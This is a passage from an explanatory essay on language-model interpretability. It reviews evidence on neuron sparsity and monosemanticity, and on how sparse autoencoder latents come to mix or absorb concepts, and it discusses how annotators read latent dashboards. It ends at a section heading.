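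This increase in loss is small given how much activity was removed, which supports the idea that strong firings account for most of the effect on the model's predictions. But a small average increase can hide serious damage to rare kinds of text. If the whole increase fell on 3% of tokens with otherwise typical loss, the loss on those tokens would nearly double.

Tigges and colleagues then examined what the strong firings do. They traced the circuit around each firing (the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output) and grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

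Grouping by circuit can reveal a single job that the input text obscures. An example in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* is a network that multiplies two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}$$

A neuron that helps to compute the first square fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large. Its single role is to track their sum, though it appears to have two meanings. There is no superposition here either, because the network has the two dimensions it needs.

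The same method may also put two unrelated topics in one mode if they reach and leave a neuron by similar routes, so the number of modes can differ from the number of meanings an annotator would find in the text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead groups activations by meaning. It uses several language-model agents to separate a neuron's activations into clusters and then refine an explanation of each cluster, which reveals multiple meanings that single-pass explanations miss. The two methods could give different counts for the same neuron without either being wrong.

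As a last test, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Using only the description, a second model was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random text. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. When the neuron was firing strongly, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

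Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to any given description. Suppose that half of the test passages activate the neuron and that the judge correctly rejects all the random ones. A description that covered only one of two equally common meanings would then score 75%. A description that scored 95% would miss one activating passage in ten. So the result makes large omissions unlikely, at least for typical neurons, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. For example, "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" could be an excellent description of a neuron with two meanings. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

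### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Most evidence that neurons hold unrelated concepts comes from their inputs, because researchers usually read the passages that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at outputs instead. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Its inputs can vary widely, but its output always points in that vector's direction if the activation is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

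The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

If neurons share concepts in the way that superposition describes, their outputs should be mixed too. Suppose that concept A activates neurons 1 and 2, concept B activates neurons 2 and 3, and concept C activates neurons 1 and 3. Later layers need a different vector for each concept, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ or $\mathbf{c}$. If each neuron adds its own vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ when it fires, then

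$$\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2=\mathbf{a},\qquad \mathbf{w}_2+\mathbf{w}_3=\mathbf{b},\qquad \mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_3=\mathbf{c}$$

Solving for the first neuron gives $\mathbf{w}_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{b})$. Neuron 1 fires on A and C, and its output adds half of each of their vectors and subtracts half of B's. On either input, a second neuron also fires and cancels the unwanted parts. The John neuron needs no such cancellation because both of its inputs require the same output.

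Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that language models routinely share neurons between unrelated outputs. It doesn't contradict the older observation that a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does.

The result depends on the method used to interpret an output vector. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector in the middle of the model into a list of tokens. It uses one linear map for each layer, calculated by averaging how small changes at that layer affect later parts of the model across many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version discards most of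 these gradients and filters out spurious tokens.

Reading outputs as tokens also means treating each token as one concept. The apostle and the password cracker have only the name "John" in common. The neuron's output is monosemantic if that word counts as a single concept, but not for someone who wants to know which John the text is about. Polysemous words cause the same difficulty for latents.

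The meaning of a direction may depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. A neuron also adds one vector at different strengths, but Hewitt optimised his vector to behave this way and does not show that the output vectors of ordinary neurons do.

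Which test matters depends on how the neuron is used. The John neuron would give false alarms on Bible text if used to detect text about password cracking, but that would not matter to someone using it to make the model output "John". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This would be expected if a neuron's effects on the output involve fewer unrelated concepts than the inputs that activate it, although the labels also gave the classifiers an advantage.

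### A smaller share, but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at every token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed at each token rose about 20-fold.

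| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share fits the claim that neurons become more selective in larger models. The rising number makes it harder to interpret everything a model does on one token, since there would be 286,000 neurons to read even if each held a single concept. Neither figure measures meaning directly, because a neuron that fires rarely can still fire on unrelated things.

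The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the needed share to 12%.

In mixture-of-experts models, some of the apparent selectivity may come from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. An expert that receives mostly numbers will contain neurons that fire only on numbers, even if they would also fire on other tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

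A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict a token but rely on only a few for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which six neurons, plus four that are always on, can replace all the MLP neurons in six layers with little effect on the prediction. Such groups covered a substantial fraction of the study's prompts but left many unexplained. Some of the unexplained prompts may involve computations that need more than a few neurons, or the search method could have missed groups that exist.

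The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what text Goodfire used, arguing that interpretability is most valuable when a model meets something unfamiliar. It suggests testing on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron with a second meaning that appears only in these kinds of text could easily pass a test against random passages.

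### GPT-2 and the residual stream

None of the new results in this debate come from GPT-2. The closest comparison is the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has about 37,000 neurons if 14,000 is 37.9% of its total. GPT-2 small has nearly the same number, 36,864. The share of neurons needed at each token is larger in this Gemma model than in any bigger model in its family. If GPT-2 small follows the same pattern, it will be among the less sparse models, but this is only a guess because its neurons have no gate and it was trained on different data.

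Even if GPT-2's neurons did not mix unrelated concepts, its residual stream still might. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model near its full capacity, but not in its neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, which would probably not be worth correcting. She also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components and finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

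GPT-2 small has 48 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so the vectors they write to it have to overlap, whether or not each neuron represents a single concept. Bloom's SAEs take the residual stream as input, where those overlapping vectors are added together.

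## Why a sparse autoencoder's latents still mix concepts

An SAE is meant to undo this overlap by giving each concept its own latent. Interference makes some false firings hard to avoid, but training adds faults too. The loss favors accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and sometimes it is lowest when a latent combines concepts or fails to fire on some cases of the concept it seems to represent.

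### Too few latents

Suppose that an SAE has only one latent to spare for two concepts, A and B. Their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. A occurs alone on a fraction $p_A$ of tokens, B alone on $p_B$, and both together on $p_{AB}$. The latent's direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from A toward B, the encoder uses the same direction, and there are no biases. The reconstruction is then the part of the activation vector that lies along the latent's direction, so the average squared error is

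$$E(\theta) = p_A\sin^2\theta + p_B\cos^2\theta + p_{AB}(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

If A occurs alone more often than B does, the error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{AB}}{p_A-p_B}$$

When the concepts never occur together, $\theta$ is zero and the latent represents A. Any joint occurrence tilts it toward B.

Suppose A occurs alone on 6% of tokens, B alone on 1%, and both on 4%. Tilting the latent 29° from A toward B minimizes the average error, lowering it from 0.05 for a pure A latent to 0.028. The tilted latent activates at 1.36 when both concepts are present, 0.87 for A alone and 0.48 for B alone.

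An annotator who reads only the top-activating examples will see passages that contain both concepts and will probably describe the combination. B alone causes one firing in eleven, and these firings are always weak, so they are easy to miss. Sampling across the range of activations, as O'Neill and colleagues recommend, would reveal them.

This fault is usually called "feature hedging", a term that *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* takes from a 2025 paper by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso. A larger dictionary gives more concepts their own latents, but rarer concepts will still lack one, and they shift the directions of the latents for concepts they occur with.

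### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few of them can be active at once. Suppose a TopK SAE has two latents for the same two concepts, A and B, but keeps only one active per token. With pure latents for A and B, it would lose one concept whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.04. The best arrangement keeps a pure latent for A and tilts the other latent 41° from B toward A, which reduces the error to 0.005. The dictionary then has one latent for A and one for "A with B", but none for B itself.

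Allowing two active latents removes that pressure, since pure latents now rebuild every token exactly, but many impure pairs do too. Suppose we tilt the two directions 20° away from each other, so that each contains a small negative amount of the other concept. The SAE can still rebuild every token exactly by using both latents. On a token with A alone, their activations are 1.23 and 0.45, so both latents respond to A and, by symmetry, to B. The TopK loss measures only reconstruction, so it is zero for both pairs. An L1 penalty would favour the pure pair, because its activations on that token add up to 1 instead of 1.67.

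Training therefore favors mixed latents when the L0 limit is too low and doesn't penalize them when it is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue this more generally in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) cite the finding that a wrong L0 makes learned directions overlap, and the suggestion that researchers choose the L0 with the least overlap. The example fits this finding, since the pure directions are perpendicular, whereas the cosine between the two latents is 0.66 when the limit is too low and −0.64 for the impure pair above.

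*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* shows the high end of the range in real SAEs. The study used about 169,000 tokens made up only of English letters to examine 36 SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. For each letter, the researchers picked the latent that best matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the token's first letter from the model's activations. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are on tokens starting with its letter.

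| L0 | Letters on which the latent fires at least half the time | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 8.9 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a given first letter fires on at least half the tokens starting with each of 8.9 letters, on average. An annotator would see it fire very often, on words with different first letters. The average counts every activation above zero, so the latent could still be specific when it fires strongly. At an L0 of 40, the latents are precise but miss most tokens that start with their letter.

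### What monosemanticity costs

Blending concepts lowered the error in each of these small cases. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* turns this into a general claim about three quantities. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error. The polysemanticity $P$ compares each of the $m$ decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the true concept directions $\mathbf{v}_\ell$:

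$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big)$$

$P$ is zero if every latent points along a single concept. For the one latent at 29° it is 0.24.

Let $R^\star(D_0,P_0)$ be the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve with distortion at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity at most $P_0$. Relaxing $P_0$ never raises $R^\star$, and it never raises the lowest distortion achievable at a fixed rate. This theorem needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter limit on polysemanticity only removes SAEs from the set of candidates, and no SAE in the remaining subset can beat the best one in the full set.

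This guarantees that monosemanticity never improves the best achievable rate or distortion, but the cost could be zero. A second theorem puts a number on it, under much stronger assumptions. All concept directions are at right angles, concepts are either present or absent, there are no biases, and each latent reads and writes whole concepts with weight one. In that setting, each time a concept occurs, a monosemantic SAE either activates a latent for it, adding one unit to the rate, or misses it, adding one unit to the distortion. Hence

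$$R + D = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

In the example with A and B, the average number of concepts is $0.06 + 0.01 + 2\times 0.04 = 0.15$. A polysemantic SAE could use one latent for A alone and another for A and B together. Its rate is 0.10 and its distortion is 0.01, because it misses B when B occurs alone. A monosemantic SAE with a latent for each concept has a rate of 0.15 and no distortion. Dropping B would lower its rate to 0.10 but raise its distortion to 0.05, so a monosemantic SAE needs a 50% higher rate to get distortion as low as the polysemantic one's. The theorem gives a general lower bound on this kind of increase. It assumes that no monosemantic SAE can match the polysemantic one at the same rate, so it doesn't show how often a higher rate is needed.

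How often concepts occur together decides whether mixing pays. Take three concepts and an SAE with two latents, both of which can be active. The best monosemantic version represents B and C and ignores A. Replacing the latent for B with one that writes A and B whenever both are present lowers the error if

$$p_{AB}+p_{ABC} > p_B+p_{BC}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. The left side is how often B occurs with A, and the right side is how often it occurs without A. Mixing therefore pays when A accompanies B more than half the time. The one-latent example at the start had no such threshold, because there the latent could include a fraction of a concept.

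*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* states that joint occurrence matters here, not correlation. Two independent concepts, each present 60% of the time, satisfy the inequality with no correlation. But most concepts in text are rare. If A is present on 1% of tokens, it can be present on more than half of B's tokens only if it is over 50 times as common there as it is overall, which is a very strong correlation. Real SAEs also have biases. If the decoder bias already supplies each concept's average value, adding some of B to a latent that fires on A helps only when B is more common with A than without it. For rare concepts in a real SAE, correlation is probably the better guide.

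The trend holds even when some of the assumptions fail. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be at right angles. Stronger pressure toward monosemantic latents still raised the rate or the distortion. They conclude that lowering polysemanticity without raising either one requires different training data. If a latent seems to mix two concepts, an annotator can usefully check how often they appear together in the SAE's training text, because a latent that suits web pages may look odd in test passages from another source.

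### Absorption

A latent can also fail to activate when its concept is present. For example, the token "short" contains two concepts, "starts with S" and "the word *short*". If their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, two pure latents would reconstruct the token with activations that add up to 2. But if the "short" latent's direction lies halfway between the two concepts, it can reconstruct the token alone with an activation of 1.41, as long as the "starts with S" latent stays off. The encoder can keep that latent off by subtracting the strength of the "short" concept from its activation, which is then 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Both solutions reconstruct the token perfectly, but training favours the single latent because its sparsity penalty is lower.

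In absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. For example, a latent for the word "short" can also encode "starts with S", so the general "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word. This causes no errors because "short" always starts with S. If the specific concept sometimes occurred without the general one, the merged latent would add the general concept by mistake.

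*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first produced the effect in artificial data with four concepts and an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then changed the data so that concept A, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only when concept B was also present. B's latent stopped firing whenever A was present, and A's latent came to reconstruct both concepts. The other two latents were unaffected.

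The same pattern turned up in Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and examined an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. This SAE reads layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents, 59 of them active on an average token. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although a linear probe finds the first letter there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction is about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

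Two interventions show that the model uses this contribution. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure is conservative because it counts a token only if none of the letter's main latents are active and one other latent clearly dominates the effect on the answer. For TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, *A Geometric View* used a related measure and found absorption on 22–32% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. At an L0 of 160 or more, the rate was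 at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE, but the latents were also much less precise.

The same study gives reason to doubt that the absorbing latent stands for a narrower concept inside the general one. Across 31 SAEs, it found 7,067 absorbing latents, and about half of the tokens they fire on do not start with the letter in question. In one small SAE, the main S latent misses 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbs 306 of them. That latent also fires on "RestController" and "estanding", so it seems to detect the letters "st" anywhere in a token. Starting with S and containing "st" are overlapping concepts, and neither includes the other. The arithmetic above still explains why an SAE would use one fewer activation on tokens that fit both, but a strict hierarchy like the one in the artificial data may be unusual.

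An annotator cannot find absorption in a list of activating examples. Every example for latent 6510 could start with S, and the label "starts with S" would still wrongly predict that the latent activates on "short". The examples for latent 1085 are variants of one word, so it looks monosemantic even though its direction contains a second concept. To find absorption, an annotator has to collect passages that contain the concept and look for those where the latent does not activate.

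A latent may be silent because the model itself represents the concept weakly, so silence alone does not prove absorption. *A Geometric View* gives the example of Indonesian verbs that begin with "me". The letter's main latents were silent on 243 verbs that the probe classified correctly, but other latents had absorbed only six of them. In TopK SAEs, a latent's value before the TopK cut can help explain its silence. With 20 active latents, the main latent still had a positive value before the cut on 85–96% of the tokens that a more specific latent had taken over, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. On those tokens, the main latent was silent because other latents had higher values.

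### Splitting and composition

A broad latent can also split into several narrow ones when the dictionary grows, as the base64 latent of Bricken and colleagues did. Splitting is often harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", which together cover the letter well. An annotator would give such latents almost the same label. Clean splitting differs from absorption because a person can state the rule that each piece follows, whereas a latent for "starts with S, except for *short* and some other words" has no such rule.

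Larger dictionaries split up what smaller ones contain, but they also add information that the smaller ones lack. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They then inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, adding it tended to improve the reconstruction, so it carried new information. Adding latents with a closer match tended to make the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice. Replacing the smaller SAE's matching latents with the new ones fixed this.

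Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". On the tokens where it is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. A small SAE therefore misses some concepts altogether, and an annotator who examines all its latents will not learn which ones.

Some latents in the larger SAEs looked like combinations of several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes can be represented with six latents, but two of them must be active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active. A larger dictionary has room for all nine, and the sparsity penalty favours using them. Unlike hedging, this fault, called composition, can occur even when the concepts,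 here colour and shape, are completely independent.

To test whether latents are made of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of similarly sized SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

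The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the components it found do not fully account for these latents. A shared component is also weak evidence that a latent is a mixture. Prieto and colleagues found that networks give overlapping directions to words that often occur together, so GPT-2 could represent Einstein as a single concept and still place its direction near those for scientists and Germany.

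Whether a composed latent counts as polysemantic depends on what we use it for. The Einstein latent responds to one thing, so an annotator who reads its examples would be right to call it monosemantic. But a researcher looking for everything GPT-2 represents about Germany also has to find the Einstein latent, and its label may not mention Germany.

### Is there one correct dictionary?

If GPT-2 has a definite list of concepts, these faults are errors that better training could remove. Otherwise, "Einstein" and "scientist plus Germany" may be equally good descriptions. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size produces such a set, because small SAEs miss concepts and large ones contain latents that break down into others. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise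 researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They credit the coloured-shapes argument to Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, whose 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, disputes the idea that a model's activations are made up entirely of canonical units.

Another reason for doubt is that training the same SAE twice, with different random starting weights, gives different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. Paulo and Belrose reported the disagreement in 2025, and later work found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall within small groups of dimensions that do recur from run to run. This suggests that training finds the same region each time but divides it differently, as it could with the impure pairs of latents that rebuild A and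 B equally well.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in it. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may therefore come from too little data. An SAE can also reconstruct activations accurately before its individual latents have settled.

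Peng and colleagues take the opposite view. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few concepts, which they call atoms, from a fixed dictionary, and prove that this dictionary is then essentially unique. No other dictionary can reconstruct every vector exactly with fewer active units, and any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many on some inputs.

This seems to rule out the nine-shape dictionary, which uses one active latent where the six-latent dictionary needs two. The theorem excludes it by assuming that the strengths of concepts vary freely. One direction fits every blue square if blue and square always have strength 1, but not if one is sometimes strong while the other is weak. In that case, the combined latents no longer give exact reconstructions. The disagreement with Leask and colleagues therefore depends partly on how freely concepts vary in strength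 in real models, which neither paper measures. A concept such as "starts with S" may not vary much.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues also prove what a small one will find. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a near-optimal loss recovers every atom for which

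$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The theorem also requires that no atom occurs only in the company of another, though a further theorem covers parent and child concepts.

The condition fits the hedging calculation, in which the latent for A tilted by 29° because the missing concept B was half as common as A. If B were present on only 0.2% of tokens, always with A, the tilt would be about one degree. A small dictionary can therefore represent its most common concepts almost purely while blending those about as rare as the ones it leaves out. But the guarantee is weak. If the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

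To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of the directions for Google's gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

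They also found that some concepts disappeared and came back as the SAE grew. In the smallest SAE, a latent for inputs starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". This fell to 24% at 2,048 latents, where a separate "ab" latent had taken over, and rose back to 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused it.

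The theory also accounts for mixed latents, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. A molecule is a combination of atoms that a small SAE merges to save room. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fires on data transformation, mathematical transforms and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. The question does not contain the word "transform", so the latent is not simply detecting a word with several senses. The largest SAE has separate latents for the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations.

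These results conflict less with those of Leask and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Peng and colleagues asked how many latents of a small SAE survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how many latents of a larger SAE already exist in a smaller one. Both results can hold if most common concepts persist while each larger dictionary adds many new ones. The stable 70% or so of the 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so the test shows a stable core but leaves most of that dictionary unchecked. A match also required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows about half of a direction's squared length to lie along other directions, so a slightly blended latent would still count as stable.

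The two groups also handled sparsity differently. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues averaged 35 to 44 active latents per token (L0), even as the dictionary grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. By Peng and colleagues' account, the Einstein latent could be a combination of concepts that would split into separate latents if more could be active at once, and the GPT-2 experiments cannot rule this out.

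The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is less encouraging about loosening the limit. A higher L0 reduced absorption but made the letter latents less precise. Across 36 SAEs and 26 letters, only 5% of cases produced a latent that closely matched its letter. Many of the other latents responded roughly to the letter being near the start of the token. That could be an atom in Peng and colleagues' sense, though not one a person would have put on the list. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they suggest looking next at the residual stream, where most GPT-2 SAEs operate.

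## How people annotate a latent

Somebody has to read text to find out what a dictionary's latents respond to. Annotators usually start from a dashboard, a page of examples and statistics about one latent. Most dashboards follow the design of Bricken and colleagues. *SAE-VIS*, an open-source library, reproduces that design and adds a view that lists the latents that score highest on a given passage. Neuronpedia also offers automatic labels that visitors can vote on and a box for testing a latent on any text, according to its *SAE Features* guide.

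### What a dashboard shows

The top-activating examples are the passages where the latent fires most strongly. They often suggest a label at once, but they leave out any meaning that produces only weak firings. Bloom says these examples can be "very misleading" and suggests that researchers look for dashboards that give the wrong impression.

The amount of text the dashboard shows also affects how well people can annotate a latent. Bricken and colleagues show four tokens on each side of the token where the latent fires. That is too little to recognise a concept such as "legal writing", which may depend on the previous paragraph. The four tokens after the firing can also mislead annotators, because a language model processes text from left to right and later tokens cannot affect whether the latent fires.

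Annotators can test their first guess about a latent by reading samples from lower activation ranges. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. This guarantees that the annotator sees weak firings, but the sample no longer has the same proportions of weak and strong firings as the text. Suppose that a latent fires 800 times at strength 1 and 200 times at strength 8, and that its label fits 30% of the weak firings and 90% of the strong ones. The label then fits 42% of all firings. An annotator who reads equal numbers from both ranges will get 60%, one who weights each firing by its strength will get 70%, and one who reads only the top examples will get 90%. Each figure correctly measures something different, so an annotation should state which one it reports.

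The activation histogram shows how many firings fall at each strength. Two separate humps may indicate two concepts, or one concept that comes in a strong and a weak form. The histogram alone cannot distinguish these cases because it contains no text. Bricken and colleagues added some information about the text by colouring each bar according to a simple computed test for the concept. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the test looked for strings made up of the letters A, C, G and T. In a grid of examples, nearly all the firings that failed the test were DNA written with spaces or punctuation, which shows that an apparent false firing can result from a fault in the definition of the concept.

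The dashboard also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes. The software finds them by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. For the Arabic-script latent, the top-scoring tokens are pieces of Arabic characters, which is evidence for the label that doesn't come from reading passages. In a one-layer model, this calculation is close to the latent's full effect. At layer 4 of GPT-2 small, eight more layers process the vector before the prediction, so the list shows only the latent's direct effect. Bricken and colleagues therefore also removed each latent's contribution and recorded how the probability of every following token changed.

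### Top examples from a single dataset

Sampling across activation ranges doesn't help if all the text comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT, which can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each coordinate as a unit and, for each one, found the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

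Unit 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection where it is described. Its top Quora questions ask what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences begin with a date. In its top sentences from the novels, characters take something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw.

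| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a coordinate | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as coordinates did, so a pattern in the top ten is poor evidence that a unit is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster lies farthest out in each one.

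A few unusual sentences can also dominate the lists. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. The changes in meaning persisted after the researchers removed such outliers.

Some meanings did carry over between collections. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. It did for 23–30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four. This is still far more than chance would produce, since the chance rate for just one collection is 1.7%.

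SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion, because a latent is inactive on almost all tokens and its direction is learned during training, whereas every sentence has a value on each of BERT's coordinates. But the choice of text still matters. The Neuronpedia dashboards for Bloom's SAEs use OpenWebText, the same collection he trained them on, so they may show little of how a latent responds to novels, program code or another language.

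### A score out of 14

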